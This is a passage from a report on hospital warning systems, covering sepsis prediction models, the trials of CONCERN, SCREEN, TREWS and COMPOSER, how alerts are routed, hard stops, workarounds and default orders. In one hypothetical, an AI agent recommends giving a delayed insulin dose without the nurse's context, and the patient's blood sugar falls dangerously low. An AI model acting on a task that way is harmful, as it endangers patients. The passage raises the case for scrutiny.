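| TREWS | Cohort, not randomised | Physicians and other prescribers | Record an evaluation of the alert | 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours |

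The death rates in the first two rows cover all eligible ward patients, while those in the last two cover only patients with sepsis, so the two pairs are not comparable.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use, and its sepsis model was already in wide use when a University of Michigan team tested it on the university's own patients in 2021. The team found the model much less accurate than Epic had reported. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, gives a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, so the model missed two in three patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alerts were wrong.

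The model also did worse when it had to predict sepsis before clinicians had begun to act. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on clinical AI, the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, in 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages seem inconsistent with a model that missed two-thirds of cases, so they probably measure how often it scored a patient with sepsis above a patient without it. If so, 53% is barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

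According to the commentary, the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis rather than sepsis. A blood culture order is a strong clue that a patient may be septic, but the doctor who placed the order already knows about it. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

Patients may still do better with the alert than without it, despite its poor accuracy. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, mention a small randomised project at one hospital in which patients in the group with Epic's score spent more of the following four weeks alive and out of hospital. They add that other hospitals have not shown the same benefit.

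Epic revised the model in 2022, and hospitals can now train it on their own patients' records. The Michigan figures are for the original version, so a hospital using the newer one needs to measure its accuracy locally.

University hospitals have reported better figures for two later systems, but even on these figures most alerts were wrong. The developers of COMPOSER, UC San Diego's system, set its threshold to catch 80% of patients with sepsis, and earlier work had found a PPV of 20.1% at that setting. TREWS, from Johns Hopkins, had a sensitivity of 82%, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The 38% is not quite a PPV, because the clinicians had seen the alert before judging and may have been influenced by it.

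### CONCERN: a display that nobody had to answer

The largest reduction in deaths in a randomised trial came from a system that did not require staff to do anything. CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses, predicts deterioration from the way nurses chart. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and at unusual times, such as the middle of the night, and to give more of the medicines prescribed for use as needed. The software uses such patterns to produce an hourly risk score, shown as green, yellow or red.

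In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, says the score was built into the patient's chart. Clinicians could click on it for more information, but it did not interrupt them or make them acknowledge an alert. This puts CONCERN at the bottom of the scale of authority, with the passive displays.

Rossetti led the trial and describes it in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (2026). It covered 60,893 patients in 74 units at four hospitals in two American health systems. Half of the units had the score and half provided usual care. The researchers excluded patients in palliative care and those who had chosen not to be resuscitated.

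NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the score and 0.95% on units without it. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial's headline figure is a 35.6% lower risk of death. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that patients on units with the score had hospital stays more than half a day shorter on average and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. They were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care.

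The rise in transfers can be interpreted in more than one way. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes the researchers hoped to reduce. Rossetti now presents the transfers as timely, and they may well be how the system saved lives, if staff moved patients before a crisis. But some of the extra patients might have recovered without intensive care. Gleason, who is enthusiastic about the trial, similarly asks whether patients who were rescued early would ever have needed rescuing.

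The trial deserves considerable weight because units were randomly assigned to get the score. But a one-third fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a coloured display, especially as Journal Watch notes that warning systems based on vital signs have had mixed results. Gleason points out that charting habits also differ between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. A nurse on a hectic shift may record vital signs long after taking them, which would give the software the wrong pattern. Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology. A second trial, by another team in hospitals with different charting rules, would provide much better evidence of whether the result holds elsewhere.

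CONCERN also detects the suspicions of staff, which counted as a flaw in Epic's model, but it does so deliberately, to alert doctors to what nurses suspect. A doctor gains nothing from an alert based on the doctor's own order, but may gain a lot from a signal that the nurse has been checking a patient every half hour. According to Columbia's description of the system, nurses often record their worries in the chart without anyone else acting on them.

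### SCREEN: an alert that required an answer

SCREEN, a trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, tested a much simpler warning and a more demanding response. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule, which gives a patient one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or below, 22 or more breaths a minute, and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours trigger an alert. The rule uses no machine learning, so SCREEN is evidence about warning staff of sepsis and only indirectly about AI.

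The bedside nurse had to notify the medical team and record that a physician had received the message. When a physician opened the patient's file, a message prompted them to assess the patient and answer yes or no to whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. A "yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours and a "no" for 12. A physician who chose to be reminded later saw the message again the next time they opened the file. The charge nurse also received a notification on a mobile device. Managers could see how often and how quickly each ward responded, and they received a report every two weeks.

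The researchers introduced the alert in stages, using a stepped-wedge design. All 45 wards started with a silent version that recorded alerts without showing them to staff. Every two months, five more wards switched to the visible version, in random order. This let the researchers compare wards with each other and with their own earlier results. Because of the pandemic, they had to lengthen two of the periods and drop some data.

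HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that 14.6% of the 29,442 patients in the screening group and 17.6% of the 30,613 in the comparison group had an alert. An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, a website that assesses intensive care trials, reports that nurses acknowledged alerts for 73.4% of the screening-group patients who had them, and physicians for 72.3%. More than a quarter of these patients had no recorded acknowledgement from a nurse, even though the hospitals required one and managers could see who had not complied.

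Death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% for patients with visible screening alerts and 3.1% for those without. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower in the alert group. Adjusting is reasonable in principle, because equal death rates could be consistent with a benefit if the alert group was sicker to begin with. Wards switched over in stages, so patients in the alert group tended to arrive later, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. On admission, 11.8% of the alert group had Covid-19, compared with 5.2% of the other group, and more of the alert group had weakened immune systems.

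But this means the whole benefit depends on the statistical model. If the model has not separated the effect of the alerts from the effects of time and the pandemic, the 15% is wrong. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as moderate for this reason. In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician rejects the claim of lower mortality and doubts that good hospital doctors should need software to identify their sickest patients.

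The alerts changed what staff did. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14.4% of patients in the screening group received an order for intravenous fluids, about twice the 6.8% in the comparison group. Over their stay on the ward, 80.8% of patients in the screening group received new antibiotics, compared with 72.2% in the comparison group.

After adjustment, some complications were more common with screening, including emergency resuscitation calls (1.0% against 0.6%), new dialysis or similar treatment for kidney failure (4.5% against 3.6%) and infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (0.6% against 0.5%), which antibiotics make more likely. Fewer screened patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria. Either the alerts caused some harm along with their benefits, or the adjustment did not fully correct for the sicker patients in the screening group.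 Hospitals that use such an alert should measure these complications as well as deaths.

### Trials that found no benefit, or harm

A randomised trial of kidney alerts by Wilson and colleagues (2021) suggests that an alert can do harm even when staff are free to ignore it. When a clinician opened the record of a patient with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, a message flagged the condition and offered a set of orders. The alert did not reduce the combined risk of worsening injury, dialysis or death. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the trial, the death rate was higher among patients with alerts than among those without.

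The reason is unclear. These hospitals accounted for a small part of the trial, and striking differences in a small subgroup often arise by chance. Or the message may have led doctors to change treatment in ways that did not suit their patients, and teaching hospitals may have had more specialists on hand to prevent this. Whatever the explanation, a hospital cannot assume that its own results will match a trial's average.

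Smaller trials of sepsis alerts have had conflicting results. Arabi and colleagues describe a trial in two intensive care units that compared an ordinary electronic alert with the same alert plus a machine-learning algorithm. Patients in the algorithm group stayed an average of 10.3 days, compared with 13.0 in the other group, and fewer of them died. However, the trial had only 142 patients, as Boussina and colleagues note, so a few deaths either way would have changed the result considerably. Two other trials in intensive care, with 442 and 417 patients, found that electronic screening made no difference to deaths. Intensive care staff already watch patients closely, so an alert has less room to improve care.

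*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies, only three of which looked at the effects of an alert in use. One was a randomised trial in an emergency department in Thailand, where 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when a machine-learning alert was used, compared with about 60% under ordinary care. The other two appear from their descriptions to be studies of COMPOSER and TREWS, both of which reported lower mortality. The review reports significant benefits for patients in two of the three studies, so the Thai trial seems to have shown faster treatment without showing that patients did better.

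### Before and after a system goes live

Hospitals usually turn on an alert everywhere at once, so they can only compare outcomes with their own from before the alert. An AHRQ rapid review of sepsis warning programmes, covering research from 2018 to 2023, found 36 before-and-after studies with no separate comparison group, and only eight primary studies that qualified for full review. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct an error that many of the studies share.

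Arabi and colleagues describe how an alert can lower the recorded death rate from sepsis without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients, and 12 of them die. It then introduces an alert, and doctors diagnose another 20 patients who are only mildly ill and would have recovered anyway. Twelve deaths among 120 patients is a death rate of 10% instead of 12%.

In the COMPOSER study, one of the more careful before-and-after studies, Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alert went live at two emergency departments with 1,152 from the 145 days after. The alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart, with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that the nurse would notify a physician immediately. Nurses chose to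 notify a physician about 55% of the time and closed only 5.9% of alerts without an answer.

COMPOSER produced very few alerts, about 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse, partly because it makes no prediction when a patient's data look too unlike the cases it learned from. Answering an alert also silenced it for 8 or 12 hours. Before the launch, physicians reviewed the alerts in real time while the system ran silently, and the developers adjusted it based on their reviews.

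The study reported that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, which would mean 22 more survivors in five months. But actual mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% before the alert to 9.5% afterwards. The rest of the benefit comes from a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. The forecast adjusted for the season, the number of patients, their age, their other illnesses and several other factors, and a rise in winter is quite plausible. Its margin of error ran from 9.8% to 13.0%, and the actual rate was just below that range.

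The number of patients with sepsis also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the extra patients all had mild cases and survived, they would have brought the death rate down from 10.3% to about 9.3%. Average severity scores were about the same before and after, which counts against this explanation. Winter infections could also account for the extra patients. Still, the study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can lead doctors to order both.

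Treatment improved only modestly. The share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis care rose from an expected 48.4% to 53.4%, and the share who received timely antibiotics rose from 82.8% to 84.6%. Deaths fell significantly at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients but not at the specialist referral hospital. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study patients who received an alert but did not have sepsis. Only about 20% of alerts were correct (the PPV), so these patients may well have been the majority of those who received alerts, and any harm from unnecessary antibiotics would have fallen on them.

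### Why a quick response can look better than it is

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Its researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert appeared before they received any antibiotics. Physician's Weekly reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% in relative terms, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

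The study shows that patients did better when a clinician quickly agreed with the alert. It doesn't directly show what would have happened without TREWS, because every patient in this comparison had an alert. Later accounts often omit this distinction. The commentary on Epic's model, for example, calls the TREWS study a trial, although nobody assigned patients or clinicians to groups.

Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly because the patient is easier to diagnose or the team is better staffed. Suppose 2,000 patients have sepsis and the speed of the response has no effect on survival. Half have typical symptoms, and 10% of them die. The other half have complicated illnesses that disguise the sepsis, and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for typical patients but only 40% for complicated ones. About 13% of the patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed would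 then die, compared with 17.5% of the others, even though faster responses saved no one.

| | Promptly confirmed | Deaths | Not promptly confirmed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| Complicated illness | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
| All patients | 1,200 | 160 (13.3%) | 800 | 140 (17.5%) |

Mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group, even though prompt confirmation has saved nobody. Researchers can correct for this if they know which patients were complicated. The TREWS team adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, so its result is much better evidence than a raw comparison. But records leave out much of what clinicians see at the bedside. The Johns Hopkins researchers found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis if the case was complex or the symptoms were unusual.

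Staffing causes a similar problem. As Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out, when an alert goes unanswered for more than three hours, the patient's team may have been small or overwhelmed. Such a team might have given worse care with or without an alert. The opposite bias can also occur, because staff may respond faster to the patients who look closest to death.

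Some of COMPOSER's developers have argued that the TREWS findings are probably severely biased because the analysis did not account for differences in the care patients were already receiving. A doctor who has begun treating a patient for sepsis will readily confirm an alert about it, so they say an alert that went off at a random time might have produced the same result. The TREWS team replied that this argument rests on unrealistic assumptions about how clinicians behave, and that adjusting for the care patients received did not change its conclusions. Members of both groups have a financial interest in sepsis software. A randomised trial of TREWS would settle the matter far better than further adjustments.

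Hospitals justify urgent treatment with studies of how quickly patients receive antibiotics, but these studies face the same difficulty. *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* lists four common weaknesses in the research behind the claim that every hour of delay increases deaths from sepsis. Studies often adjusted for few differences between patients, included patients who waited a very long time for antibiotics, combined sepsis with the much more dangerous septic shock, and assumed that each hour of delay did equal harm.

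In a small analysis from the CONCERN trial, Rossetti reports on 54 patients whose risk score had risen in the two days before an unplanned move to intensive care. Each hour between the rise and the move was associated with 28% higher odds of death. If the wait caused this increase, a one-day delay would multiply the odds of death more than 370 times, which is implausible. Patients who moved quickly must have differed from the others in ways besides the wait.

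The COMPOSER study also leaves unclear how much the nurse's response to an alert speeds up treatment. For an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness, the study's model predicted antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse had promised to notify a physician, and 14.5 hours if the nurse had suspected no infection. Notifying the physician may explain some of that gap of nearly seven hours. But when a nurse suspects no infection, the patient's sepsis is usually hard to recognise, and a physician might have been slow to recognise it too.

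Hospitals should therefore be wary of using these comparisons to justify making responses compulsory. Requiring all staff to confirm alerts within three hours would not raise the survival rate of complicated patients to that of straightforward ones.

### Who should get the alert first?

Hospitals have tried at least five routes from an alert to a treatment decision. Researchers have usually tested each route with a different prediction system, so the results show each route's advantages and drawbacks but not which route is best.

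UC San Diego sent COMPOSER's alerts to nurses because nurses in the emergency department open patients' charts often. A physician there may have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see an alert only on opening that patient's chart. Nurses also filter the alerts; they notified a physician in only about 55% of cases, which spared physicians many interruptions. This filtering depends on nurses being free to decide that an alert isn't worth passing on, and on their being right. The study did not report how many of the alerts that nurses didn't pass on concerned patients with sepsis.

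TREWS sent its alerts to the treating clinician for evaluation. This removes a step because that clinician can also order treatment, but the clinician may be busy elsewhere. Clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, compared with 13% for Epic's model at one health system. But they evaluated only 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours.

SCREEN alerted the nurse, the charge nurse and the physicians together. If one person misses the alert, another may see it. But several people must deal with every false alarm, and each may assume that someone else is handling it.

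Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor calculates a risk score from the electronic record. Nurses at a remote centre review the records of high-risk patients and then contact the rapid response team at the hospital. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the system with those who reached it at hospitals that did not have the system yet. Mortality within 30 days of an alert was lower at the hospitals with the system.

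This comparison was not randomised, and hospitals that got the system earlier may have differed from the rest. But it is stronger than a simple before-and-after study. The same score identified patients at both sets of hospitals, so the result could not improve just because doctors had started to diagnose milder cases.

Remote nurses have time to read a record and can discard alerts with an obvious explanation, but they cannot see the patient. Elven Mitchell, a Kaiser nurse, estimated that about half of the alerts that pass this check are false. Remote review therefore moves only part of the work away from the ward.

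At Duke University Hospital, nurses monitored the Sepsis Watch system and called the emergency department physician about patients at risk. In a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk by another measure, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. That is few enough for a nurse to call about each one. A phone call is harder to ignore than a message on a screen, and it lets the physician ask questions and explain a disagreement.

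A physician who gets a call wants to know why the system flagged the patient, but the model did not provide a clear reason. Some staff came up with their own explanations, which were wrong. A made-up reason can persuade a physician to trust a bad alert or dismiss a good one, so a nurse does better to report the patient's condition and say that the reason for the score is unknown.

Boussina and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had reported patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch. Duke has since built a similar model for general deterioration. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says the model went live in May 2025 for patients on units between ordinary wards and intensive care, after the team had checked its predictions on current patients for a year. By April 2026 Duke was extending it across its health system. The predictions performed well in that check, but this is not evidence that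 patients benefit.

The most direct route from warning to response is an automatic call to the rapid response team, which Nahass and colleagues linked to lower mortality. Automatic calls avoid the delay when a ward nurse hesitates to summon senior colleagues, but they also remove the nurse's chance to say that the patient is fine.

*Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) reports that systems that notify someone other than the patient's own nurse are becoming more common. Rossetti gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong. A nurse delays a patient's insulin because the meal has not arrived, and gives the patient crackers. An AI agent set up to shorten hospital stays detects that the insulin is late and, in line with the protocol, recommends that a junior doctor give it. The doctor does, and the patient's blood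 sugar falls dangerously low. The record shows that the dose was missed but not why, which only the nurse could have explained.

*It Takes Two to Make It Right*, an operations management study, treats nurses' responses to sepsis alerts as a cause of physicians' compliance with the steps of sepsis care. If nurses do have this influence, a hospital that studies only physicians will misjudge why an alert succeeds or fails. Compliance is a limited measure, however, because departing from the protocol may be better care, as in Adam Hart's case.

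### Advisory against directive

No study of these systems compared an advisory alert with a directive version of the same alert. SCREEN comes closest because staff had to respond, but its comparison group saw no alert, so its results can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the obligation to respond. In SCREEN, that obligation was to communicate and to assess the patient. No trial described here required staff to give fluids or antibiotics because of an alert.

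Comparing CONCERN with SCREEN cannot show that passive displays work better, because the two trials used different predictions, in different countries, on patients with very different risks of dying. If CONCERN's result holds, it shows that an alert can help patients without obliging anyone to act. Hospitals that want to require a response therefore have to show that the requirement adds to the benefit.

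A trial could test this fairly easily by running the same alert, at the same threshold, on all of a hospital's wards. On half the wards, chosen at random, nurses could dismiss the alert after examining the patient. On the rest, nurses would have to follow the protocol until a physician released them from it. The researchers would need to follow every patient who had an alert, including those who turned out not to have sepsis.

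## What happens when an alert blocks an action or sets the default?

A hard stop can change what clinicians do far more than an ordinary alert, and a default order can do so without interrupting anyone. But the extra step a hard stop requires before an order goes through can leave a patient without a drug they need. With a default, a patient can get a test or treatment that nobody has really decided on.

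Most of the evidence comes from studies of fixed rules about prescriptions, tests and referrals rather than AI warnings. Nobody has compared advisory and directive versions of the same sepsis alert, so the nearest substitute is these studies, which show what happens when a hospital takes part of a decision away from its staff.

### How well hard stops work

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues reviewed 32 studies for *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (2018). Hard stops improved process measures, such as whether clinicians ordered the right test, in 88% of the studies that looked at them, and outcomes in 79%. These outcomes included both the delivery of care, which improved in 11 of 15 studies, and patients' health, which improved in only half of the studies that measured it. TechTarget's article about the review, *Hard Stops in EHRs,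 Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, swaps the 88% and 79% figures but is useful for its detail.

The successes include fewer blood clots among trauma patients, fewer hypersensitivity reactions to drugs, and fewer unnecessary MRI scans for low back pain.

Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and three favoured hard stops. One found that a hard stop saved significantly more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. The fourth study, on orders to renew a patient's restraints, found no difference between the two, though both worked better than no alert. No study compared how often patients were harmed under each kind. The case for hard stops over soft stops therefore rests mostly on better staff compliance, which helps patients only if the rule is right for them.

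### The warfarin trial

Brian Strom and his colleagues tested a hard stop against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The rule looked right for nearly everyone. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed, and Strom told Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, that this was one of very few drug interactions shown to matter.

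Pharmacists at the university's hospitals already called prescribers who ordered the two drugs together. The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop was so obviously better that relying on phone calls for some patients would be unethical. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the board then asked for monitoring so that the trial could end early if patients were being harmed.

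In August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the hard stop or the usual phone calls. Nearly all were resident physicians, who are still in training, and the rest were nurse practitioners. If a clinician in the hard-stop group ordered both drugs, or ordered one for a patient already on the other, a window appeared with a message that the system could not process the order. The clinician could get past it by stating in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or by calling the pharmacist. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because a determined clinician could still get the order through.

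A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the phone-call group, a change in prescribing that few alerts have matched.

But four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. The ethics board had earlier worried about the patients without the hard stop, but it ended the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months, to protect the patients with it. Penn Medicine said that none of the four came to harm, although HealthExec quotes Strom as saying that the alert "caused harm."

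Strom thought the clinicians had probably got distracted partway through the order and never called the pharmacist. This risk was lower with the phone calls, because the pharmacist had to make them. If nobody followed up, the patient probably received both drugs with the phone calls, but only one with the hard stop.

David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital wrote in an editorial that the antibiotic is the best single drug for some serious infections. He considered delaying it riskier for those patients than the drug combination the alert was meant to prevent.

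The trial's main measure could not detect this problem. It counted clinicians as giving the desired response whether they sensibly chose another drug or forgot to reorder an essential one, so the delays were probably counted as successes. The researchers found the delays only because they were also monitoring what happened to patients.

If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded like those in the phone-call group, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to the desired response. The actual number was 111, so the hard stop prevented about 85 additional orders, with one treatment delayed for every 21 orders prevented. To judge whether the hard stop was worth having, a hospital would need to know how often it delays treatment and how many serious bleeds it prevents. Four delays are too few to give a reliable rate, and the trial did not establish how many serious bleeds those 85 orders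 would have caused.

The built-in exception was also too narrow. It covered patients who needed the antibiotic to prevent pneumonia, and required only a few words in the order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes the delayed antibiotics as necessary for treatment, which the exception did not cover, so those patients depended on someone making a phone call.

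The hospitals continued the pharmacists' calls. About 300 of their patients a year were still receiving both drugs in 2010, sometimes for good reason, as in some patients with HIV. Strom said that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, for cases such as a pregnant woman being prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

An alert that requires a response without blocking the order may achieve very little. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians had to respond to it, but it worked no better than the ordinary commercial alert, which they could ignore. The two trials involved different drugs and comparison groups, so they can't show exactly which feature made the difference,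 but they suggest that blocking the order mattered more than requiring a response.

### Workarounds

Staff who cannot override an alert may find a way around it. Ten of the studies that Powers and colleagues reviewed reported on users' experience, and three of those found that staff disliked hard stops and avoided them. In one, clinicians had to record the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy before they could finish a note. Some stopped using the note template, and the purpose appeared in the records no more often than before. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the alert's threshold. In the third, many physicians completed a compulsory pain assessment in the quickest way, even when this made the record inaccurate or contradictory.

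At least two of these were compulsory forms that a clinician could complete alone. If the test is whether someone else has to approve, they are closer to soft stops. They still show a serious problem, because a false entry does more damage than an open override. It misleads the next clinician who reads the record and makes the hospital think that staff are complying.

Where staff accepted hard stops, researchers credited the hospital's efforts to involve users, revise the alert repeatedly and respond quickly to complaints. In one study, they also credited how rarely the alert appeared. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity that works to prevent drug errors, similarly recommends including physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, according to AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds*.

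### Why people leave a default alone

There are three common explanations for why people keep a default. Changing it takes effort, and even a few clicks matter to someone busy. People may also take it as a recommendation, so a doctor who sees a seven-day supply of a drug already filled in assumes seven days is normal. Or they may not notice the default.

The consequences depend on why doctors accept the default. If they accept it to save effort, a doctor with a strong reason to choose something else will usually do so. If they treat it as advice, its quality depends on how carefully it was chosen, and whoever chose it may not have had this kind of patient in mind. If they don't notice it, nobody has made a decision about the patient, even though the order carries a doctor's name. The record of the order could look the same in all three cases.

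After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions, some hospitals there set opioid defaults. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* reports that administrators valued the accompanying alerts for making prescribers aware of the limits. But the limit is a legal maximum, not a recommended amount, so a default set at the limit could increase prescribing. If a system fills in seven days, a doctor who would have chosen two may leave it at seven. A hospital that wants less prescribing therefore needs to check what doctors chose before it set the default.

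### Trials of default referrals

A trial at 11 American hospitals tested a default order for a palliative care consultation. The system ordered the consultation unless a doctor cancelled it, whereas under usual care a doctor had to request it. Palliative care specialists relieve the symptoms and distress of serious illness, and patients often see them late or not at all. The patients in the trial were at least 65 and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The hospitals introduced the default in stages, in random order.

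Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, reports that 43.9% of patients with a default order for palliative care had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and that they had it sooner. Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, according to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*.

About 83% of patients under usual care had no palliative care consultation. If doctors had considered and rejected one for all of them, they would have cancelled far more than a tenth of the default orders. In most cases doctors had probably just not requested a consultation, and the default corrected the omission.

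Katherine Courtright, who led the trial, took the low cancellation rate as a sign that clinicians found the default acceptable. She may well be right, but doctors who never noticed the order would produce the same low rate. To tell the difference, researchers could check whether doctors cancelled more often for patients who plainly had no use for a consultation. If not, the doctors probably weren't looking at the orders closely.

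More than half of the patients with the default order had no consultation, although their doctors had rarely cancelled the order. HealthDay suggests that the hospitals may have had too few staff. Hospital stays averaged 4.9 days with the default and 5 without. HealthDay also reports that stays were almost 10% shorter for patients who had a consultation because of the default. That figure must be an estimate, since nobody can observe which patients would otherwise have gone without a consultation.

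A more recent trial, *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), is closer to an AI alert because an algorithm identified its 562 outpatients with advanced cancer from their electronic records. Of those with a default order, 44% had a palliative care consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. They were also less likely to receive cancer drugs near the end of life (6% versus 16%). Both results measure the care patients received, so they do not show that patients felt better or lived longer.

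Doctors in this trial had to give a reason if they cancelled the order. The intervention therefore combined a default with a feature of a soft stop, and the results can't separate their effects. Requiring a reason does let a hospital see why doctors cancel orders, and it can learn from this whether the algorithm is picking the wrong patients.

Doctors may also object less to a consultation than to other changes. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a 2025 review of attempts to reduce unnecessary care, found favourable results in only five of 13 studies of order sets and preference lists, which are prepared menus of tests and treatments. The proportion was similar for alerts, at 12 of 28 studies. Changing the options a computer offers therefore does not always change what doctors do, although these studies took place in primary care and a prepared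 menu does not always include a default.

Pushing every patient towards the same treatment can also hurt those who need something else. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a hospital that used an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. Surgical-site infections then rose, although the researchers said the rate stayed within acceptable limits. The study compared patients before and after the change, so something else may have caused the rise. A surgeon who sees an alert can reject its advice, but a default stop date would shorten the course for every patient unless somebody remembered to extend it.

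### Blood tests that follow a sepsis alert

Some hospitals now attach an order to a sepsis alert, usually for a test of lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis. The University of Toledo's *Sepsis Alert Lactate, Standing Order* (2023) introduced this at the university's medical centre. In a draft revision, which cites a presentation from May 2026, when a patient reaches a set sepsis score, a nurse reviews their risk factors. If the patient meets the criteria and has had no lactate test in the past six hours, a message prompts the nurse to order one. The nurse tells the responsible physician, who has to enter a cancellation if they do not want the test.

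The test goes ahead even if the physician never approves it or reads the message. This saves time when the physician is busy, and the nurse's review means a person has assessed the patient before anyone draws blood. But under the draft, only the physician can cancel the test. A nurse who thinks it is pointless even though the patient meets the criteria would have to persuade the physician to cancel it. The order is therefore a default for the physician but close to a directive alert for the nurse. Melissa Beebe described her position at UC Davis in much the same way.

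Dartmouth Health uses a default at a later stage than Toledo, where a score starts the process. *Automated Lactate Reflex for Sepsis Order Set* (Cervinski and Mercado, 2025), a memo to the health system's clinicians, explains that lactate orders now include a question about whether to repeat the test if the first result is abnormal. If the clinician orders the test from the sepsis order set, the answer is already set to "Yes." The clinician has suspected sepsis and chosen the order set before this default applies, so it fills in a detail of a decision the clinician has already made.

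Neither document establishes that machine learning is involved. Toledo's draft does not explain how the hospital calculates its score, and Dartmouth's default is triggered by a test result. Neither reports whether patients benefited. Both documents show that hospitals can already turn a warning into an order, and a hospital could easily connect an AI score to the same process.

### Blocking compared with pre-selecting

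Hard stops and defaults are opposites in what happens when staff do nothing.

| | Hard stop | Default order |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The patient does not get what the clinician ordered | The patient gets what the system ordered |
| How staff depart from it | Call a pharmacist or another authorised person | Change or cancel the order |
| Who knows about the departure | The clinician and the person who approves it | Possibly only the clinician |
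| What a hospital may overlook | Orders that staff abandoned although the patient needed them | Orders that staff never considered |

When a hard stop blocks an order, the clinician knows it has been blocked and has to explain the case to somebody else, who may spot a mistake or become a bottleneck. A default is easy to change, so it seems to leave the clinician's authority intact, but the clinician can easily miss that there was a decision to make.

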